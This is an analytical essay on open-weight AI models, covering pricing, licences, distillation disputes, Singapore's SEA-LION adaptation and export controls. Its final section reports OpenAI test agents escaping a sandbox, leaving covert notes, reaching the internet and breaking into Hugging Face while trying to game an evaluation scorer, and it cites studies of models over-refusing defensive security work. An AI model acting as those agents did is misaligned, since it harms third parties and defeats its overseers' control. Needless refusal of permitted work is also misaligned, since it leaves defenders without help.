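When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, the closed model R1 most resembled. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips.

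OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40 per million output tokens before the end of the month. OpenAI had already presented o3-mini as a cheaper option in December, before R1 was released, so R1 may not explain the low price. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models hardly changed between May and September 2025, while open models kept improving. They think cheap open models probably restrain what closed developers charge, though nobody can observe what prices would have been without those models.

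Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its previous model, K2.6. On 17 July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared K3 with other models by running them all through the same tests and calculating the average cost per task. This is fairer than comparing prices per token, because some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same task.

| Model | Ability compared with K3 | Cost per task | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
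|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (weights published ten days later) | – | $0.94 | $940 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | About the same | $1.80 | $1,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Higher | $1.04 | $1,040 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Lower: 51 points to K3's 57 | $0.32 | $320 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | Lower: 44 points to K3's 57 | $0.04 | $40 |

A company that chose K3 over Opus 4.8, a closed model of similar ability, would have saved $860, or 48%, on a thousand tasks. But for $100 more than K3, it could have used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was better than both. Weaker open models offered much larger savings. If DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle the company's work, it would have cost about a twenty-fourth as much as K3.

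K3 was also slow. On a test of longer office assignments, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it took 56 minutes on average, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. It wrote 120,000 tokens per assignment, compared with 42,000 for K2.6. At list prices, the output alone cost $1.80 per assignment with K3 and 17 cents with K2.6, more than a tenfold increase, although the price per token had not quite quadrupled.

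Moonshot has since reversed part of the increase. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is a third less than K3 and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro and Opus scored almost the same on one test of office work, but Opus did much better on a set of very hard exam questions. Moonshot set this price before publishing the weights, when nobody else could host the model, so competition between hosts of K3.1 Pro can't explain the cut. Cheaper models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi are a more likely reason.

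### A licence that restricts the hosts

On the day the weights came out, seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). One day is too short for a price war to develop, but Moonshot's licence also makes one less likely. The licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*) requires any business that sells access to the model to have a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Companies that run K3 purely for internal use don't need one.

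In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3 on their cloud services, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage.

A fee of this kind raises the lowest price that competition can reach. A host that spends *c* on computing per million tokens and pays the developer a share *s* of its revenue breaks even at a price of *c*/(1 − *s*). R1 has an MIT licence, so *s* is zero and hosts can undercut each other until the price is close to *c*. With a 30% share, the lowest sustainable price is *c*/0.7, or 43% above the cost of computing. K3's weights are free to download, but if the large hosts accept these terms, Moonshot will collect something like a royalty on most paid use of K3.

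The newsletter Interconnected attributes the new licence to Moonshot's need for money, since the company had paid to train its models while others earned revenue from hosting them. But closing K3 altogether would have been risky. Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted little interest, while its later open models gained users in the United States. Moonshot also lacks the chips to serve everyone itself, and had to pause new sign-ups after launching K3.

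### Few customers switched in 2025

Nagle and Yue found that surprisingly few customers chose the cheaper open models. Between May and September 2025, open models handled 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned 4% of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic took in $2.7 million there, about 62% of the total for the ten largest developers, while DeepSeek, the leading open developer, took in $76,000. Many customers paid more for models that did worse on the usual tests. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same price and test scores.

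To put a value on this, they took each closed model in each week from June to August 2025 and looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's usage to it on paper. Customers' total spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they picked the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for worldwide spending on such services in 2025:

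0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

This is a rough estimate. OpenRouter carries about 1% of the market at most, and its customers may be unusual. The calculation also assumes that test scores capture everything a buyer cares about. Some of the saving doesn't depend on openness, because many customers could have switched to a newer, cheaper closed model instead. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more existing users of open models would have to pay if those models didn't exist, and found it was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. That range leaves out any effect open models have in holding down the prices of closed ones, which may be worth more.

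Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why customers stay, though they can't tell which matter most. Tests may miss qualities such as reliability. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model must redo much of that work to switch. Customers can hold a large supplier responsible when things go wrong. Managers may not know about the alternatives, or may fear blame for an unusual choice. Some wrongly believe that foreign agents can read what they type into a Chinese model even if it runs on their own machines. Better information would correct the misunderstandings, but switching would still cost money, so much of the $24.8 billion may not be waste.

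Usage has changed a great deal since then. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the venture investor Tunguz found that by mid-2026 open-weight models generated 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. Revenue must be split more evenly or still favour closed models. If open models still cost 16% as much as closed ones, as in 2025, they would earn only about a quarter of the revenue. Their share would be higher if the price gap has narrowed, which it may have. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the typical leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Switching is also easiest on OpenRouter, and a bank with a three-year contract and staff trained on one chatbot will move more slowly, if at all.

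### How long a closed model stays ahead

The price a closed developer can charge depends partly on how soon customers can get something similar for less. Nagle and Yue measured how long open models took to match the best closed score on GPQA, a science test. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

The improvement seems to have stopped there. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, looking at models since January, it estimated the lag at four months, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis instead and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. K3's lag was similar. Artificial Analysis rated it comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23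 April, 95 days before anyone could download K3's weights.

The gap varies between skills, which these averages don't show. Open models are six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI, and about seven months behind in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. Published tests may also overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that many of the most impressive recent advances in closed models don't show up on public tests. If he is right, customers who preferred closed models may have noticed advantages that Nagle and Yue's data could not capture.

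### The industry letter and its signatories

By August 2026, well over 200 companies and organisations had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter hosted by Microsoft that Landay answered. It argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without "paying frontier-model prices for every task". It says companies can keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems, run smaller, specialised ones for everything else, and take their data and adapted models to another supplier. The letter adds that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud services and applications as well as among developers, and that competition "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared".

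Many of the signatories would profit if models became cheaper. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent them out. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten make their money hosting open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them. For all of these firms, a model is a complement, a product that customers need alongside the firm's own. A customer who pays less for the model has more to spend on chips and will probably use more of them.

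The argument may still be right, since buyers of AI also gain from low prices, and many of them signed too. But the letter is hardly a neutral assessment, and it does not discuss the possibility that the money saved on models will go to a few sellers of computing. The signatories also include OpenAI and Google, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but not Anthropic.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, focuses more on power than on price. It argues that a handful of closed developers could gain enough influence over regulators to get rules that keep newcomers out. It also acknowledges that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites Linux and Android as evidence that businesses can earn a great deal from open systems. Android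 is an awkward example for anyone worried about concentration, because Google gave it away and became one of the two companies that control the market for phone software.

### Computing power stays in few hands

Widder, Whittaker and West had made the opposing case three years earlier in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that open models let more people use, adapt and inspect AI, but argue that openness doesn't redistribute the scarce resources needed to build and run them. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, carefully prepared data and a lot of skilled labour, and running one for millions of customers takes still more computing power. Only a few companies have all of these resources, and even the most idealistic open projects usually rent their computers from the big technology firms.

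Widder and colleagues also argue that open releases can strengthen those firms. If outside developers build on a company's model and tools, the company sets the standards for everyone else, gets free improvements from volunteers, and can easily add the best ideas to its own products. They noticed that some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the companies it was supposed to threaten.

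R1 and K3 are evidence against part of this argument. In 2023 Widder and colleagues wrote that, with few exceptions, only a handful of large technology corporations could create and deploy large AI systems. Three years later, K3's developer, a start-up founded around the time they were writing, had a model within about three months of the frontier. Few start-ups could do the same, but there are now more serious developers, and several of the new ones publish their weights.

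Their point about deployment has held up much better. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a company would need 20 of them just to store the model. At the early-2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, they would cost $500,000. Most businesses will therefore use K3 through a host, if they use it at all, and Moonshot has approached the three largest American cloud companies about hosting it. Those companies would gain from hosting K3 even if it hurt the developers of closed models, but all three also have large interests in closed models. Google makes its own, Microsoft is a commercial partner of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

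Openness has given model developers more rivals and customers a wider choice of hosts, but it has brought less competition to the suppliers of chips and data centres. They are much the same companies as before, and every new model, open or closed, adds to demand for what they sell.

### Meta's change of course

Any competition from open models depends on companies continuing to publish them. Using data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer. Developers who publish anyway must be counting on later gains, such as a larger group of outside programmers who know their models. A company that stops expecting those gains has little reason to keep publishing.

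Meta had been the best-known publisher of model weights since Llama 2 in 2023. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first closed flagship, without releasing the weights or a paper describing the architecture. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* argues that this did little damage because five other large developers were already publishing strong models, most of them under permissive licences. It suggests that the same decision a year earlier might have left few strong open-weight models.

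Meta partly returned to open releases in October with the restricted weights of Muse Spark Open, about six months after the closed launch. Interconnected notes that Alibaba has also experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. Moonshot moved from closed models to open ones, then added a fee for large hosts. These companies treat openness as a business decision that they review when circumstances change.

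The field survived the loss of one supplier, as AI Central says, but the remaining suppliers are less independent of each other than their number suggests. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese firms, and a single government could stop them all. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new models, while some officials in Washington want to punish the firms that make them.

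The copies of K3 that people already have will keep working, but that does little for competition, and prices at the frontier depend on the next open release. If open releases stop while closed developers keep improving their models, K3 will be a year behind in a year, and customers who need the best model will again have only closed ones to choose from.

### Innovation or copying?

Companies that train closed models also complain that their open rivals copy them through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This can be far cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. China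 Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

Some well-placed Americans doubt that copying explains K3 either. Uren cites Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI. Ball would seem to have every reason to agree with Kratsios, but he wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less effective. A student model used to learn from full written answers. Now that models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps, much of their skill comes from practice in elaborate simulated environments, which developers can hide much more easily than answers.

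Moonshot also made technical choices that it couldn't have found in a chatbot's replies. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes two changes to the architecture and a design that splits much of the network into 896 specialised parts, or "experts", and uses only 16 at a time. Moonshot says that these changes and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. None of this rules out distillation, since a company can design an efficient network and then train it partly on a competitor's answers.

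If Moonshot had published its training data, outsiders could investigate the accusation. Anyone can search Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples for text that another model wrote. Nobody can search K3's weights this way, so the public has only an accusation, a denial and the opinions of experts who haven't seen the evidence.

If the accusation is true, it matters for investment as well as for fairness. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open models would then be largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Suppose a developer spends *F* on training a model and earns an extra profit of *m* per month for the *L* months before a cheap equivalent appears. The developer profits from the investment only if *mL* is greater than *F*. At $500 million a month, a four-month lead would justify spending up to $2 billion, but a two-month lead only $1 billion. Faster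 copying would therefore reduce funding for the research that both sides depend on.

Closed models seem to stay profitable for longer than open models take to catch up. In mid-2025 open models were about three months behind, but closed models still earned 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter because most customers didn't switch when a cheaper equivalent appeared. Those customers paid more than they needed to, which gave developers more time to recover what they had spent. Developers will have less time if customers elsewhere start switching as readily as those on OpenRouter apparently have since then.

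The industry letter calls for the law to distinguish between kinds of distillation. It describes distillation as an ordinary technique that developers also use on their own models, and proposes targeted rules and contracts to deal with unlawful extraction. This is sensible in principle, but contracts are hard to enforce against a company abroad that hides who is sending the requests. Developers of open models have begun to want similar protection. The licence on K3's weights doesn't forbid distillation, but Databricks, which sells access to Moonshot's models, prohibits its customers from using the output to train a competing model.

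## SEA-LION: adapting published models to local languages

A cheap model is of little use to people whose language it handles badly. In September 2026 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion weights, scored 71 on tests in Indonesian and 5 on similar tests in Burmese, where random guessing scores about zero. Large developers may never find it worthwhile to close that gap. According to the adaptability argument, others can do so if the weights are public.

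AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, builds its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models by taking models that other developers have published and training them further on the region's languages. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists two other regional families, Sailor and SeaLLM, whose makers used the same approach.

### How AI Singapore adapts a model

In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) started version 3 from Google's Gemma 2, a base model with 9 billion weights, because it did best on multilingual tests. They also used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to check that their method worked on a weaker base model.

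The next step is continued training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on new text. Ng and colleagues used 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in South-East Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. They chose this mixture after trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. A model that trains only on new languages tends to lose abilities it already had, and including English and code limits this loss.

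The team then fine-tuned the models in two rounds. The first used 9.5 million examples of instructions and answers, mostly in English, on reasoning, maths and code. The second used 7.3 million, including 5 million that larger Gemma and Qwen models had generated in South-East Asian languages. The team followed this with preference training and several rounds of merging, which combines the corresponding weights of related models into one model. Merging can undo earlier gains. When the team merged the original Llama and two of its relatives into the new model, conversation in Thai and Vietnamese improved, but the score on Tamil language tasks fell from 46.6 to 35.4. A final merge raised it to 43.6.

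Version 4.8, which AI Singapore describes in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), starts from two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and adds a form of distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer to a request. A much larger Nemotron model, called the teacher, then calculates the probability it would give each possible next token at each point in that answer. If *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* the teacher's, training reduces the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible tokens. The sum is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes, which a fixed set of example answers might not cover.

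### Gains by language

AI Singapore tests its models on SEA-HELM, a test suite that native speakers help write so that it doesn't consist of translated American exam questions. The table compares both sizes of version 4.8 with the Nvidia models they are based on.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion weights) | SEA-LION 30B | Change | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion weights) | SEA-LION 120B | Change |
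|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | +7.4 | 5.0 | 31.4 | +26.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | +6.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 | +4.1 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | +0.5 | 70.8 | 73.1 | +2.3 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | +4.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 | +4.6 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | +10.6 | 21.8 | 56.4 | +34.5 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 | 56.6 | 68.7 | +12.1 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | +4.1 | 55.3 | 70.4 | +15.1 |
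| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | +4.7 | 49.3 | 63.4 | +14.1 |

Adaptation helped the larger model most in the languages where its base model was weakest, Burmese and Tamil, which account for about three fifths of its total gain. Burmese is still far behind the rest. The larger model gained three times as much as the smaller one from less than a quarter of the continued training (33.5 billion tokens against 150 billion). This may be partly because its base model, Nemotron 3 Super, started with oddly low scores in Thai and Vietnamese, below those of the smaller Nemotron 3 model.

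Some abilities got worse. On a test of recognising requests and answers that are unsafe in a local context, the larger model's score fell from 55 to 49 in Indonesian, though it rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil. The Indonesian drop may be another case of further training accidentally weakening safeguards.

The gains in version 3 were larger on average, though AI Singapore has since changed the tests. Llama's score rose from 41.5 to 61.8 and Gemma's from 55.3 to 69.4, and both models also improved in English. On the Tamil language tasks, the unadapted Gemma scored 52.3 and the adapted Llama 43.6, so a team that starts with a weaker base model may not be able to make up the difference through adaptation.

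### The cost of adaptation

AI Singapore reports its computing in hours, from which a rough price follows. Continued training of the larger model took 32 Nvidia H200 chips for 187 hours, and the later training began with 112 chips and ran for 24 hours:

32 × 187 + 112 × 24 ≈ 8,700 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, the price Ai2 assumed for the older H100 chip, this comes to about $17,000. Even at double that price, it would be about 1% of the $2.75 million for Olmo 3. The smaller model needed about half as many hours.

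These figures leave out failed experiments, data collection and salaries, which probably cost far more. The technical report names 41 contributors, and Singapore's National Research Foundation pays for the project. But computing power, the largest obstacle to building a model from scratch, is a minor expense for a team that starts from someone else's weights.

### Changes of base model

Because adapting a published model is cheap, AI Singapore has been able to change suppliers several times. It used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, then Gemma 3. TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Version 4.5 used a newer Qwen model, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, and version 4.8 used an Nvidia model.

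Test scores probably explain much of the move away from Meta. In Ng and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 scored lower on the region's languages than Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2. Qwen3 then covered 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba provided technical support. Meta's decision to launch a closed flagship can't have been the reason, since it came five months later. The technical report doesn't explain the choice of Nemotron, although it lists Nvidia as a joint maker of the new models.

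The suppliers have commercial reasons to help. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) describes the city as a proving ground for rival American and Chinese business models. A company that supplies the base model for a national project may later sell cloud services or chips to its users. AI Singapore has benefited from this rivalry so far because it can keep its tests and training data when it changes supplier and needs to repeat only the training.

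### Which changes need the weights

People can adapt a closed model to some extent without access to its weights. A Thai bank, for example, can add a glossary, sample answers and its own documents to each request. If the developer offers a fine-tuning service, the bank can also upload examples to train the model further.

Such a service could reproduce a good part of what AI Singapore does. In version 3, continued training raised the average score by 6 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, while the two rounds of fine-tuning added about 17 and 18. The fine-tuning might have achieved less without the earlier continued training on 200 billion tokens. But version 4.8 improved in Filipino, which was included in the fine-tuning examples but not in the continued training.

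Other changes need the weights themselves. Fine-tuning services are designed for sets of examples, not for hundreds of billions of tokens of raw text. Merging requires the weights of every model involved, and AI Singapore's distillation method needs detailed probabilities from a teacher model, whose weights Nvidia also publishes openly. Someone with the weights can also compress a model to fit a small machine. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* says that the Gemma 3 version of SEA-LION runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

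Both technical reports compare SEA-LION only with other open-weight models. The scores are good evidence that further training improves such a model, but a strong closed model might handle Tamil better without adaptation. The closed model may be the better choice for users who can afford it and can send their data abroad.

### Advantages of holding a copy

Some users can't send their data abroad. A clinic can keep patients' records on site if it runs SEA-LION on its own laptop, but not if it uses a hosted copy. Many users of larger models will use hosted copies because the 120-billion-weight version takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

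A copy of a model's weights also stays the same until its owner changes it. AI Singapore ran each test eight times because a language model's answers vary between runs. Anyone with the same weights and test settings can repeat the tests in five years and should get similar averages.

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an AI developer, compares having a copy of a model to owning instead of renting. He notes that three providers handle about 88% of the requests that American businesses send to AI models through APIs. If one of these providers withdraws a model, many customers lose it at once.

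### The Fable 5 restriction of June 2026

Anthropic's customers experienced such a withdrawal on Friday 12 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

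Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models were unaffected and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

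On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days. Lawyers still disagree about whether the government can treat a reply to a foreign user as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the question unsettled.

A similar order could not have disabled copies of SEA-LION that people had already downloaded. But SEA-LION is not a substitute for Fable 5. A software company that relied on Fable for difficult programming would have done better with one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed online throughout.

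Makers of other models quickly advertised their independence. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare presents all three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but developers can't build such models in a day or two, so the work must have begun earlier.

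### What an adapted model inherits

AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. A Tamil document takes up about five times as much of the model's limited memory for text and needs far more computing to process. Because AI Singapore has the weights, it could replace the tokenizer, but it would also have to change and retrain the parts of the network that read and produce tokens, and it has left this for later. SEA-HELM doesn't yet cover Khmer or Lao, so its scores don't measure how well the model works for their speakers.

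Political slant is harder to measure. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Chinese models contain the Communist Party's controls on information and spread them when people abroad adopt the models. This is a reasonable worry for the Qwen versions of SEA-LION, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and the regional training added only 100 billion, or less than 0.3%. None of SEA-HELM's eight categories tests for political bias, so a high score doesn't show that a model is free of it.

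Changing the base model may not fully remove such a slant, because Qwen also generated some of the fine-tuning examples for the Llama and Gemma versions. American models have their own political leanings too. But because researchers in the region have access to the weights, they can test for bias and try to train it out without asking the supplier for permission.

The original models' licence terms also carry over to the adapted versions. Ng and colleagues announced version 3 under the permissive MIT licence, but AI Singapore can't waive Meta's or Google's conditions on the underlying weights. The team considered licences when deciding which models to merge.

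### Dependence on foreign developers

Singapore can pay for a team of 41 people, but this would be much harder for Laos or Cambodia. Countries that use published weights must also find their own computing power, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. Another Lawfare article compares China's open models to the subsidised telephone equipment China once supplied to Ethiopia, which took years to regain some bargaining power. On this view, free weights are a way to sell the chips, cloud services and maintenance that go with them. The comparison fits Singapore less well, because AI Singapore has changed base models repeatedly and much more easily than a country can replace a telephone network.

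SEA-LION still depends on someone publishing a good base model. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through an API. If regulators apply this to published weights, AI Singapore could send requests to a new Chinese model through its API but could not retrain it.

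*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. Chinese officials had already discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer, and CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

A complete ban seems unlikely. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the outright prohibitions cover large models trained on sensitive national data and agents for defence and core government work. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected that developers could release basic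 models freely but would need a security review for frontier models. SEA-LION's base models are small by current standards and might well count as basic.

If Chinese releases stopped, the Qwen models that AI Singapore already has would gradually fall behind. AI Singapore could keep using models from Nvidia, whose chip sales benefit from free models. But Nvidia is an American company, and after June 2026 AI Singapore can't assume that Washington won't interfere with Nvidia's future releases.

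## The Hugging Face break-in: defenders who ran an open model

Holding a copy of a model can also matter in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site's security staff tried to use closed models to work out what the intruder had done, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai had released a month earlier. Supporters of open models now cite the episode as evidence that publishing weights makes people safer, which is the most disputed claim made for openness.

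### From a test to a break-in

The break-in turned out to be an accident caused by OpenAI, which was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the limits of the models' abilities. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, took most of the actions that followed.

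OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and some of the agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed, and a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call saw no need to stop the tests. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

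On 10 July an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

Two employees of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within hours, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject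 the results. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get around, so the break-in gained them nothing. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage.

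Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate three days later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it already had, and so realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted its part the next day.

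### What the closed models blocked

The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. To analyse it with AI, Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. Providers of closed models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not name the providers. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

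Defenders had met such refusals before. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work, such as analysing malicious software, where the models refused 34% of requests. They refused 22% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 12% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim of permission from those requests, the rate fell to 14%. They suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too.

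All three models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. More recent evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that his team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in its own software. Neither would finish, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports in *The Defender's Window* that when he asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then fixed them.

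### How much GLM-5.2 mattered

GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation, but Hugging Face's monitoring system, which also uses language models, had already raised the alarm. Engineers still had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected servers and replace the credentials, although some headlines implied that GLM-5.2 fought off the attack alone. The company's own estimate of "hours instead of days" compares AI analysis with slower methods, not GLM-5.2 with a closed model. To measure what the open model added, researchers would need to give similar teams the same logs and different tools.

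A closed model with its filters relaxed could presumably have analyzed the logs just as well. The refusals came from a policy, which a provider can change without releasing a model's weights. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from the incident that American models should refuse less. Keeping the data in-house is a stronger argument for open weights than avoiding refusals, because the company could do that only with a model it could run itself.

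It also needed suitable machines and people who knew how to use them. A reader commenting on the announcement asked whether a firm with few chips could get by with a much smaller model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace a provider's fees with the cost of computing, engineering and checking results. If a weaker model raises many false alarms, the staff time spent on them may cost more than the company saves in fees.

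### A closed system did the damage

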